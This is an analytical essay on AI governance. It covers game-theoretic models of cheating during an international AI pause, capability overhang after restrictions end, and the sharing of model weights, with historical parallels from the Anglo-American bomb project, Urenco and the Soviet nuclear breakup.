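The follower in the main example depends heavily on the leader, since its own research is only as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute. A stronger follower relies less on copying, so it slows down less as it catches up, and it benefits more from growing compute. In the next table, the follower always starts six months behind.

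| Follower | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month of possible cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Gets 81% of its progress from diffusion (main example) | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Gets 61% from diffusion | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Gets 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Has half the leader's compute and no diffusion | 6.0 | Never possible |
| Has the same compute as the leader and no diffusion | 4.4 | Never possible |

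Deterring the follower in the last row takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough, and these two countries could at least begin an agreement.

China may be stronger than the follower in Gan's main example. In the October 2025 count that Abecassis and colleagues reproduce, it had about a fifth as many known AI chips as the United States. If Chinese researchers used their chips as productively as Americans used theirs, China would catch up in about 8.5 months, according to Gan's formula for a follower with no diffusion. Cooperation would then become too expensive before month 5, and any diffusion would make this happen sooner.

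The US lead may also be shrinking. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a widely followed ranking. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until the previous month, so the result suggests a short lag on that measure but does not show that China had caught up.

If the countries were exactly level, a secret programme would put the cheat ahead immediately. The leader's response window in the main example would be zero, so no amount of monitoring would be enough. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would have to be to decide the contest. If a decisive lead equals the progress a country would make in its first 12 months at full speed, equal countries can cooperate until month 12.4. If six months' worth is enough, they can never cooperate.

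A large lead gives the leader more time to respond, but it can also make the follower less willing to cooperate. Gan's main example assumes that each country would get half the strategic control in an open race. If the leader would get 55% instead, the follower also expects a smaller share from cooperation. It therefore has more reason to break out, and cooperation is possible only until month 10.8. At 60%, cooperation is possible only until month 2.9.

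### The last months before a restart

The leader is vulnerable only until it has responded to a breakout or the pause ends on schedule, whichever comes first. From month 31.8 of the 36-month pause, the follower no longer has time to overtake the leader in the 4.2 months that remain.

The weakest period in the main example is therefore the 13 months from month 18.9 to month 31.8, when a secret programme would have time to overtake and deterring it would cost more than the governments would pay. Gan suggests an earlier restart as one remedy, and the model's numbers give a rough deadline. At month 18.9 the follower needs 6.89 months to catch up, so a restart within that time would come too soon for it to overtake. The longest pause without a weak period would last just under 26 months, or about 31 with matched safety research.

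With the numbers in Gan's main example, the weak period of a five-year pause like Plan A's would last more than three years. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret programme would need more than a decade, but it assumes a small stock of hidden chips, whereas the follower in Gan's model cheats with its normal research capacity. That is closer to a government using its licensed data centres for forbidden work, which on-site inspectors would be more likely to notice.

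Even so, in Gan's equations, cheating for only the last three months of the 36-month pause would close about three quarters of the gap. The game does not put a value on this head start.

How much a follower gains by cheating depends on what it can do with a temporary lead. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting. The follower overtakes the leader during the pause, but the leader still reaches the final level of AI first, at month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to learn from, and it does research at about 13% of the leader's pace. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating at any point in the pause. It would have a stronger motive if it could use a brief lead before the leader recovered, for instance to launch a cyberattack.

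The leader could cheat too, and any secret progress would add to the advantage it already had. The main example assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, cooperation is possible only until month 12.4.

### Assumptions behind the dates

Gan analyses each review date separately and does not work backwards from the end of the agreement. The 2.5 points for mutual restraint assume that the pause lasts. If both governments could foresee that it would fail at month 18.9, continuing to pause at month 18 would be worth less than 2.5 points, and both would be more tempted to break out. The pause could then fail earlier, as cooperation does in finitely repeated games. But Gan notes that the prospect of repeated renewals could make governments more willing to cooperate.

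The payoffs matter even more. They imply a 40% chance of catastrophe in an open race, but in the simulation it is 80% for a race that starts immediately and 2.3% for a 36-month pause that both countries observe. If governments used the simulated figures, the leader would at first rather let the follower win than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Safety research during the pause would make racing less dangerous, and cooperation would be possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the technology were much safer, with a 28% risk in a race, governments would have less reason to accept a pause, and cooperation would fail almost at once.

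The simulated benefits of a pause also depend on what happens after one country reaches the final level of AI. Gan's main assumption is that this ends the danger from both countries' programmes, for example because the AI can intervene to stop the other country's programme. Under that assumption, a 24-month pause leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe, compared with 79% if the follower's programme continues regardless.

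In the model, inspectors never raise a false alarm, and both governments always believe them. The only drawback of monitoring is the resources it uses, but in reality letting foreign inspectors into data centres could also expose military secrets. False alarms, distrust of the inspectors or the risk to secrets would make an agreement harder to sustain.

In the model, compute grows at the same rate whatever the governments do. In practice, a government that expected the pause to fail might build data centres faster, and its rival might do the same. If compute doubled every three months, the last month in which cooperation is possible would be month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. Limits on new chips would make it later.

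## The jump in capability when restrictions are lifted

In Gan's model, compute grows over time, so a secret programme is faster the later it starts. A lawful programme that starts after a sunset would gain in the same way, without having to hide. Researchers call the unused potential that builds up under restrictions an overhang, and developers can use it at once when the restrictions end. If the overhang is large, developers might make years of progress within months of a sunset.

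### What builds up during a monopoly

Chips are the easiest part of an overhang to count. Members would keep buying them for permitted uses and could switch many of them to frontier research on the first day it became legal. In mid-2026, the largest data centre known to Epoch AI had the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, it could complete a training run of 10^27 operations in about six weeks. Data centres built only to run finished models would be less useful.

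Methods also accumulate, because members' researchers could keep testing ideas on small models and would read whatever the project published or leaked. Under Plan A, an international body would decide which published methods were too dangerous to use. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that a country breaking the deal could apply all the forbidden methods almost immediately.

Under a monopoly, the exclusive project's AI keeps improving while its members' own models stay below the threshold. This creates a gap that a full pause would not, because in a pause nobody advances and every developer restarts from roughly where it stopped. The world's best AI might not improve on the day the monopoly ends, but the number of governments able to build something like it could rise from none to several. A member that received the project's weights would close the gap overnight, and one that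 received only a description of what had worked would still avoid years of failed experiments.

The project might also have been developing AI more slowly than its chips allowed, as MacAskill hopes it would at dangerous moments. Members competing with each other would have less reason to hold back.

### The replay identity

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* offers a way to measure the part of an overhang that comes from chips. Suppose that a developer's compute grows at a constant rate *G*, starting from *K*<sub>0</sub>, and that it spends a share *x*<sub>0</sub> on making its AI more capable. After *u* months, its research compute is

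*x*<sub>0</sub>*K*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>*Gu*</sup>

A second developer has the same growing supply of chips but starts *τ* months later and spends a share *x* on research. At the same stage of its programme, its research compute is

*xK*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>*G*(*τ* + *u*)</sup>

The two amounts are equal at every stage if

*x* = *x*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*Gτ*</sup>

In the main scenario of Gan's paper, compute doubles every six months and half of it goes to research. A programme that starts a year late has four times as much compute, so it can match the original programme's research compute with one eighth of its total. Both programmes' compute grows at the same rate from then on, so one eighth remains enough, and the late programme reaches every milestone exactly a year after the original would have. Gan calls this result the replay identity.

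Gan aims to make AI safer. A developer could first put all its compute into safety research, then replay the original path with a small share of its compute and keep the rest on safety. In Gan's scenario, this reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8%, from 75% at full speed, even if safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to work. The developer could also use the same spare compute to speed up development.

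Countries in a race would probably choose speed. If the late programme kept half its compute on research, it would start with four times the original amount of research compute. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the programme would start twice as fast. By Gan's equations, it would then take about 11 months to make progress that would originally have taken 18. Starting a year late would therefore delay the finish by only about five months.

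### Five years of growth

Compute has recently grown more slowly than in Gan's scenario. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI, which published the analysis, sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. The total stock of AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

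If members' compute grew 2.5-fold a year during a five-year monopoly, they would have about 98 times as much at the end (2.5<sup>5</sup>). Under the square-root rule, research would start about 10 times faster than if it had begun five years earlier. The table applies the same calculation to other growth rates. The last column shows how long a programme starting after five years would take to make the progress that would have taken 18 months at the start of the monopoly.

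| Growth in compute per year | Compute after five years | Starting speed of research | Time needed instead of 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (roughly Plan A's rate from 2034) | 10 times | 3 times | 6 months |
| 2.5-fold (chip sales since 2024) | 98 times | 10 times | 2.5 months |
| 3.3-fold (total capacity since 2022) | 390 times | 20 times | 6 weeks |
| 4-fold (Gan's scenario) | 1,000 times | 32 times | 4 weeks |

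The calculation assumes that members spend the same share of compute on research as they would have five years earlier, that their chips suit the work, and that they have people who know how to use them. It could also be too low, because it leaves out any better methods and any help from the project's models.

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder* reports that the AI Futures Project estimates ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, 98 times the compute would make it 25 times faster. Plan A's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then failed, an explosion that would once have taken a year could take a day.

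Chip counts may also understate what chips can do. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. If AI agents do most of the research after a sunset, the number of agents a country can run may matter more than its raw computing power.

Five more years of growth at this pace are far from certain. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that each tenfold increase in scale will lengthen the time between starting a project and using the result. The overhang would also differ greatly between countries. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

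### Methods that need few chips

A cap on training runs would probably do little to stop members from improving their methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used to develop each one. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, or under a limit of eight H100 chips. Nine of the 36 took hardly any compute to develop, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics.

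However, the compute behind a typical innovation is rising. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation will require about 10^24 operations on the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, so a cap at that level might slow progress. The limit in MacAskill's draft treaty is a thousand times higher.

Better methods multiply the effect of extra chips. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued for five years while compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the largest run a member could afford would have about 24,000 times the effective compute of one at the start. The true figure would probably be much lower, because Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments and much of the work needed to show that a method still helps at large scale. Members could not legally do that work until the sunset. But the project could do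 it for them, and its staff would know the results.

### The evidence against a large jump

There is little historical evidence that a technology leaps forward after a ban. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, written in late 2023, Jeffrey Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress. He searched for cases where something external had stopped a technology while its main input kept improving, and rapid growth had followed, and his short answer to the title question was "No".

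The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, and the record rose little until 1963. Jet engines had improved greatly in the meantime, and once drivers put them in cars, the record rose very fast for two years, then stalled again just short of the old trend. Few people spent much money on the record, so the delay in using jet engines may be weak evidence about a technology that governments badly want.

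Heninger later considered the US navy between the wars, after readers suggested it. The tonnage figures seemed to show a similar pattern, but he came to distrust them and didn't see the pattern in the other great powers' fleets, except possibly Italy's. The size of a navy also depends mostly on how threatened a country feels. American shipyards built so quickly in the 1940s because the country was at war.

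He suggested several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with other rules. When American biologists ended their moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments in 1975, for example, they adopted strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and skilled people, who may not return quickly. And if AI developers stop buying chips, chipmakers have less money and less reason to improve their products.

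These reasons apply better to a full pause than to an exclusive project. Commercial AI would continue below the threshold, so members and the project would still buy chips, and engineers would still have careers in the field. Extending the monopoly would delay the jump, but the overhang would keep growing. Unlike every technology in the survey, AI can also do research on its own successors. Heninger thought AI progress would more likely resume at its old rate or slower, but he still considered an overhang plausible enough to worry about.

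AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, also from 2023, argues that a jump would require the restriction to end suddenly and developers to be able to catch up with where they would have been. If they can only resume at the old rate, a two-year pause delays everything by two years. Presumably they would catch up partway.

Developers are unlikely to catch up fully after a pause because they learn from each large training run how to do the next. A run of 10^28 operations would go better if the same people had completed one of 10^27 a year before. A paused industry also lacks the stronger models that would bring in revenue, attract researchers and help with the research itself. In a monopoly, the project would gain this experience. A member whose engineers had worked there could use it immediately, while a member that had sent nobody would be closer to the position of a developer coming out of a pause.

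### A six-week delay

Short delays may be easy to make up. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would postpone pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project the next day, estimates that this would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate puts the figure slightly too low.

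The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Rules that slow the research itself have a larger effect in the same modelling. If a company waited 14 days before using each new model for AI research throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. Lifland projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months.

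These results come from a model, and nobody has observed them in practice yet. A developer that put off large runs for years also could not make up all the lost time, because some research requires a stronger AI model. But the contrast suggests that a monopoly that banned only large training runs would leave members much of their potential to advance.

### When a delay is worth most

A jump after the sunset would offset some of the time the monopoly had gained. In the example with 2.5-fold growth, members wait five years and then complete 18 months of progress in two and a half months. They gain 60 months and then lose more than 15, which still looks worthwhile if every month counts equally.

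The months after the restart are probably more valuable than the months before it. The AI Futures Project cares most about slowing down late in an intelligence explosion, when rushing is most dangerous and more capable AI could help with safety research. Despite the overhang, it prefers an international agreement to American restraint alone because it thinks an agreement could gain years, and potentially decades, rather than about one year.

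In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith counts overhangs among the ways restraint could do harm, because society might not have adapted to the built-up progress. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, also notes that any compute that escapes the rules becomes more dangerous as methods improve. He thinks it is a mistake to picture a single pause after which the "dam breaks" and the race resumes as before. He would keep restraints in place at each new level of capability and allow the next step once developers had met a safety standard.

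Nick Bostrom is more wary of long delays. In a 2026 analysis that Carlsmith summarises, Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, many of whom would die waiting for the benefits of superintelligence. He finds that a delay of more than a few years would rarely be worth it for these people, even if governments could start and stop AI development perfectly. The result depends mainly on how fast the risk from AI falls during the delay. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and would accept a longer delay. On either view, a monopoly that ends in a rush is worth less, because the rush cancels some of the safety gained by waiting.

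### How an expected jump encourages preparation

The larger the jump governments expect, the more a short head start is worth. If research runs at 10 times its original speed, a country that begins a month before its rival gains about ten months of progress at the old pace. At the 25-fold increase estimated by the AI Futures Project, a week's lead is worth almost half a year of progress at the old pace. If 18 months of progress take only two and a half months, a member that needs ten or eleven weeks to move its customers off its chips and assemble a team will start as the first country finishes.

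A government that expected a jump in capability when restrictions were lifted would prepare more for it, and its lawful preparations would add to the overhang. Its rivals would then expect a faster race and prepare more themselves.

Governments would also be more tempted to cheat near the end. If a few weeks' lead might decide the race, a government could think it worth risking exposure to start early, even though the work would soon be legal. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* adds that fear alone could lead a country to cheat, since one that suspected its rival of starting early would be tempted to start first.

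Governments could make the jump smaller by ending the restrictions gradually. *Cruxes for overhang* suggests a ceiling on training compute that rises over time, or a move to safety checks on large runs, instead of a ceiling that disappears on a set date. Governments could also agree to limit the share of compute that each country spends on frontier research, but the limit would have to be strict. By the replay identity, after five years of 2.5-fold growth, a country could follow the original path with about half of one per cent of its compute, so inspectors would have to confirm that the other 99.5% was being used for something else.

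## Equal endowment: what Britain took home from the wartime bomb project

A rapid restart is most alarming for a government that expects to begin behind its rivals. An exclusive project could try to remove that fear by promising equal endowment, in which every member leaves with the same AI capability. No AI project has tested the idea, but Britain expected a share from the American atomic bomb project and did not get one. Britain joined the project in 1943. Congress cut it off in 1946, and Britain needed six more years to test its own bomb.

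### Promises made in wartime

Britain decided to build an atomic bomb before the United States did. When President Roosevelt proposed a joint project in 1941, Britain showed little interest because its scientists thought they were ahead, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. A year later the Americans had overtaken them. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Winston Churchill that British research was "a dwindling asset". Fakley's *The British Mission* reports that Britain spent about half a million pounds on the bomb in 1943, while the Americans expected their project to cost more than a billion dollars.

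Roosevelt and Churchill combined the British and American bomb projects at Quebec in August 1943. The preamble to Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) explains that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste war resources, and that the United States was therefore bearing far more of the cost. Scientists working on the same problem could exchange information freely, but the two governments would share information about designing and running large plants only under special arrangements, where that helped finish the bomb sooner. The American president would decide what commercial benefits Britain received after the war.

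Churchill got a broader promise in September 1944 at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, where the two leaders initialled a note. *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* reproduces the note, which said that "full collaboration" on military and commercial uses would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it. Roosevelt told nobody in his government and died the following April. American officials could not find their copy, so Churchill sent them a photograph of his in July 1945. The American copy turned up years later among a naval aide's papers, apparently because someone had assumed that "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the bomb project, had to do with naval guns.

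In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, thought this covered building atomic plants. In *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an extract from his memoirs, Truman recalls replying in April 1946 that he would not have signed the memorandum if anyone had told him it meant this. Attlee answered in June that Britain had supported the American project in the "confident belief" that the United States would share what it learned.

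Congress settled the argument with the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The Act made it a crime, punishable by death in some cases, to pass restricted atomic information to other countries, including allies. The recent arrest of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union, had strengthened the case for secrecy. Members of Congress had voted without knowing about the wartime agreements. Churchill told Parliament that in January 1952 he had shown the text of the Quebec Agreement to Senator Brien McMahon, who had introduced the law (Hansard, 1954).

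Roosevelt, who made the promise at Hyde Park, was dead, and Truman's government no longer needed British help to finish the bomb. A promise of equal endowment would face the same danger, because it would have to be kept just as the project stopped needing its junior members. The Hyde Park promise was especially weak because it was a secret note between two leaders. A treaty ratified by legislatures would be harder to disown, though Congress could still override it with a later law.

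Britain did have some leverage in uranium. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally, and stocks piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 Britain agreed to let the United States have most of the ore. The new agreement also replaced the Quebec terms, which had required British consent before the United States used the bomb. In return, the United States agreed to exchange information in nine areas, which it interpreted more narrowly than Britain wanted, according to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a memorandum by Arneson, a State Department official.

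### What the scientists carried home

Nineteen British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb, and six of them led joint groups. About 35 more worked on uranium enrichment at Berkeley. William Penney, one of the scientists at Los Alamos, later directed the design of the British bomb. But the Americans had kept the British out of the groups that prepared plutonium and studied its chemistry and metallurgy.

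This gap mattered because Britain chose to make a plutonium bomb. A reactor cost less than an enrichment plant with the same output, so ministers approved a reactor in December 1945. British scientists had gained some experience of reactors and plutonium separation at a joint laboratory in Montreal, but they had to work out much of the rest themselves. On 8 January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided to go ahead with the bomb. The first large reactor started up in October 1950 and the second in June 1951. Britain tested its bomb on 3 October 1952, a month before the United States tested a hydrogen bomb.

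Nobody can say exactly how long the cut-off delayed Britain, which was also short of money, coal and skilled workers that American blueprints would not have supplied. It is clearer that the two countries duplicated work. When they resumed cooperation on weapons in 1958, they found that their designs from the previous eleven years were "remarkably similar", Fakley writes.

The cut-off also damaged trust. In June 1947 the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told the American ambassador that people in Britain felt the United States had not kept the Quebec and Hyde Park arrangements, according to *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State* (Douglas, 1947). That year a British official, Roger Makins, suggested a more modest settlement, in which the Americans would hand over what they had learned before the 1946 law took effect. His proposal, recorded in a State Department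 memorandum, was close to equal endowment, in which each partner would leave with the joint project's knowledge at the time the partnership ended.

Britain regained full cooperation only after it had built its own weapons. In November 1957 it successfully tested a hydrogen bomb design. The July 1958 agreement, published by Her Majesty's Stationery Office as *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes* (1958), mentions both countries' "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Eisenhower (1958) also singled out Britain's progress when he approved the agreement. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had also made Washington keener on allies. Still, other governments could reasonably conclude that the way to get the leading country's help was to show they could manage without it.

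### The case for equal endowment

Suppose that countries A and B will both start national AI programmes when the monopoly ends. If they start level, each gets 2 points. If only one prepares, it gets 4 points for its head start and the other gets 0. Preparing subtracts 1 point from a country's total.

| | B waits | B prepares |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A prepares** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

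Each country does better by preparing, whatever the other does, so both give up a point and neither gains on the other. Now suppose the project gives both countries the same capability when it ends, and this cancels three quarters of any head start. A country that prepares alone then gains half a point of advantage but still gives up a full point. Waiting becomes the better choice, even for a country that knows its rival is preparing. In this example, the endowment only has to cancel more than half of what preparation would gain, so it need not make the countries exactly equal.

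Britain's wartime conduct gives this argument some support. While Churchill expected a share, Britain put its best people into the American project and built no large plants at home. It started planning for plutonium production in September 1945, after the war had ended and the Americans had stopped supplying information until the governments could agree on new terms. But wartime Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for a separate programme, so trusting the promise may have made little difference.

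Britain would probably have wanted a bomb even with a fair settlement. Its scientists had drawn up plans for a national research establishment in November 1944, almost two years before Congress acted. Attlee later explained that the United States might have withdrawn into isolation and left Britain undefended. Bevin told the ministers who approved the bomb, "We could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly". American help might only have let Britain finish sooner. Equal endowment addresses a government's fear of starting behind but does nothing to reduce its wish for an independent programme.

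### Equal weights and unequal chips

The simplest endowment would be to give every member a copy of the project's final model weights. A member with few chips would then be much like Britain in 1946, when its scientists knew how to design a bomb but had no plutonium.

The October 2025 chip count gives a rough idea of the difference. China had about 21% as many chips as the United States, and the other G7 countries together had about 7%. If they all used the same model for AI research, and quadrupling compute only doubled the speed, China would work at about 46% of the American pace and the other G7 countries together at about 27%. This assumes that they all devote the same share of their chips to research and that nobody learns from the leader. Copying would narrow the gap, but differences in power supply and skilled staff could widen it.

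A member government that expected to receive the weights of the world's best model would therefore have little reason to spend years training a weaker one. It would have more reason to buy chips, because each chip would be worth more with a better model to run on it. In the game above, the endowment would cancel a head start in software but not one in hardware.

The project could also divide its data centres, but this would be much harder to agree on because members would not have paid equally for them. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the United States would invest more than three times as much as the other eight founders combined. An American government would be unlikely to let New Zealand leave with as many chips as the United States, and New Zealand could hardly use them all. Dividing the chips in proportion to investment would be easier to accept, but it would preserve the inequality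 that the endowment was supposed to remove.

### The danger of more copies

Handing out weights is also irreversible. If researchers later found that a model could help make a biological weapon, the project could correct its own copy but could not recall the others. A government that held the weights could train away the model's safeguards, and so could whoever next took power there. Forethought's draft defines a model as secure if nobody can steal it, even with a state-level cyberattack, and nobody can realistically alter it into an unsafe one. Giving each member a copy would make both conditions much harder to meet.

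Every additional copy is another target for thieves. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 2% chance of losing its copy in any year, independently of the others. The chance of a theft within five years is just under 10% with one holder and about 60% with nine. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a thief would pick the holder with the weakest security.

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had this problem at Urenco, the consortium through which they had shared centrifuge technology for enriching uranium since the early 1970s. The three governments agreed on minimum security standards, but each enforced them in its own country. In May 1972 a Dutch subcontractor hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Under the rules, anyone from a fourth country needed approval from the governments' joint committee to see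 confidential information. Nobody asked the committee about Khan. He also worked briefly as a translator at the Dutch enrichment site in Almelo, and returned to Pakistan in 1975.

The junior energy minister Norman Lamont told Parliament that the Dutch had not reported the apparent breach to their partners until long afterwards, and that Britain had received no satisfactory explanation (Hansard, 1979). Britain had asked for a full report only in April 1979, when allegations were appearing in the press.

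The delay probably helped Pakistan. Khan had learned which companies made centrifuge parts, and Pakistan needed foreign suppliers because its own industry was small. One part was the inverter, which controls a centrifuge's electricity supply. Britain did not restrict exports of suitable inverters until November 1978. Tam Dalyell, the member of parliament who raised the case, argued that an earlier warning might have led to earlier controls.

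The Dutch inquiry could not prove conclusively that Khan had deliberately taken secret data, according to the published version quoted in Kernenergie in Nederland. The National Security Archive, however, states that Pakistan used technology he had stolen and then helped Iran's centrifuge programme. A single lapse by one partner thus spread the consortium's technology to two countries outside it.

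Khan's employers also had years to raise the alarm, and Pakistan still had to build an enrichment plant. Someone who stole a finished AI model could use it as soon as they had enough chips.

Klaus Fuchs, one of the nineteen British scientists at Los Alamos, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949, three years before Britain did. A leak from an AI project could likewise give its technology to an outsider before some members had received their promised share.

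Equal endowment would also make it harder for the members to keep some limits after the sunset. As Gan's model shows, a government has less time to respond to a breakout by a rival of similar strength.

The timing of the handover also involves a trade-off. If members received the weights early, they could be sure of their share, but any of them could use it to break out while the monopoly still applied. Waiting until the last day would require members to trust a promise like Roosevelt's until then, and those that did not trust it would prepare for it to be broken.

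### Splitting the weights

Forethought's draft would split the encrypted weights among the nine founders, but only if this proves technically feasible. Each founder would have a claim on the model but no usable copy, and unlocking the weights would require two thirds of the founders, or six, to agree.

One standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the decryption key in a curve. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and six determine the curve of a fifth-degree polynomial. The key is the height at which this last curve crosses the vertical axis, and each founder holds one other point on it. Any six founders can calculate the key together, but five who pool their points learn nothing about it.

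Splitting the key would greatly reduce the fear that one government could take the stored model, and a thief would have to steal from six founders instead of one. It would give less protection while the model was in use, because a data centre has to decrypt the weights to run them, and half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. Special chips can keep weights encrypted everywhere outside the processor, but a government that seized the building would have time and physical access to attack the chips.

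The split would also leave founders unsure of what they would get at the sunset. Any four could keep the project's model locked by refusing to cooperate. A founder with a strong national programme might want that, because losing access to it would hurt weaker members more. The others could foresee this, so they would still have reason to prepare.

The legal and technical rules also conflict. Releasing the weights is a major decision under the draft, so the United States could block it. But six of the other eight founders could unlock the weights without American consent if they had the encrypted files and somewhere to run the model. American negotiators would probably object to that, but if the key required American participation, the other founders would again fear dependence.

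### Access without possession

The project could instead keep the weights and guarantee every member the right to use the model. Forethought's proposal already includes a limited version of this, in which countries that stay outside the project but refrain from frontier training could buy cheap, restricted access over the internet. A sunset agreement could make access a lasting right for former members and give each a fixed share of the project's computing power.

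This would help most with the fear of having no frontier AI at all, which is likely the main worry for a country too small to race. A member with few chips would also gain more from shared computing power than from a copy of the weights. The project could correct a dangerous flaw for everyone at once and would have far fewer copies to guard.

Members would still fear losing access. The project can cut off a member that misuses the model, but it could use the same power to punish a member in an unrelated dispute. The agreement could require a two-thirds vote to cut a member off, and could place some of the data centres in the countries that depend on them. A host could then keep the machines running during a dispute, but it could also seize them and try to extract the weights. Armed forces would be reluctant to rely on a model that foreign operators could monitor, wherever it ran.

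Attlee might have accepted some form of access. According to Truman, Attlee's government wanted the United States in 1946 either to make atomic weapons available to Britain or to supply the data needed to make them. Britain had both from the late 1950s. The United States supplied bombs for British aircraft, under American custody, while Britain went on producing its own. Britain already had a weapons programme by then, so we can't tell from this whether an earlier offer would have prevented one. But a guarantee of access would have had to address more than military fear, because Bevin wanted a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it", which an American bomb on loan would not have given him.

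## Unplanned collapse: the Soviet arsenal after 1991 and what AI would add

A promise of model weights or lasting access is worth something only if an institution still exists to keep it. In December 1991 the Soviet Union broke up with no plan for who would inherit its nuclear arsenal, and about 29,000 weapons ended up in four new countries. Within five years all the warheads outside Russia were returned to Russia, and none is known to have reached anyone else.

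### One arsenal in four countries

Russia had more than two thirds of the Soviet weapons, according to Budjeryn's *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (2022). Ukraine suddenly had the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world, and Kazakhstan the fourth-largest. The table gives Budjeryn's figures for strategic weapons and removal dates from the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance*.

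| | Warheads on long-range missiles | Nuclear cruise missiles for bombers | Last strategic weapon left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 1,240 | About 600 | June 1996 |
| Kazakhstan | 1,040 | 370 | April 1995 |
| Belarus | 81 | None | November 1996 |

There were also thousands of tactical weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. Estimates for Ukraine alone range from 2,600, according to Budjeryn, to 4,200, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's upper estimate.

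None of the three countries could fire the weapons it had. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, and Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the joint forces of the former Soviet republics, held the authority to launch. Orders to the missiles travelled through underground cables from Moscow, and nobody could simply divide that system along the new borders. In January 1992 Yeltsin told the US secretary of state, James Baker, that Russia was considering swapping a minor part during routine maintenance, which would disable the missiles in the other three countries. The National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016) includes the American cable reporting this.

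The tactical weapons went to Russia first because they were the easiest to steal or move. A former commander told Budjeryn that the Soviet army had quietly begun bringing them back in the late 1980s. In December 1991 the four countries agreed that the rest would be in Russia by 1 July 1992. Ukraine suspended its shipments in March 1992 but soon resumed them, and the last one left in May.

### Bargaining over weapons they could not use

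The strategic weapons took longer, because the missiles gave their hosts something to bargain with. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed START, a treaty cutting long-range nuclear forces, five months before the breakup. Washington wanted Russia alone to take the Soviet Union's place in the treaty. But Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus could keep American inspectors out and obstruct the removal of the missiles, and all three insisted on joining as equals.

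A country that joined START as a successor to the Soviet Union might also claim to be a nuclear power under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The Lisbon Protocol of 23 May 1992 addressed this by making all three countries parties to START while committing them to join the NPT as states without nuclear weapons. Their presidents also promised in letters to eliminate every nuclear weapon on their territory within seven years.

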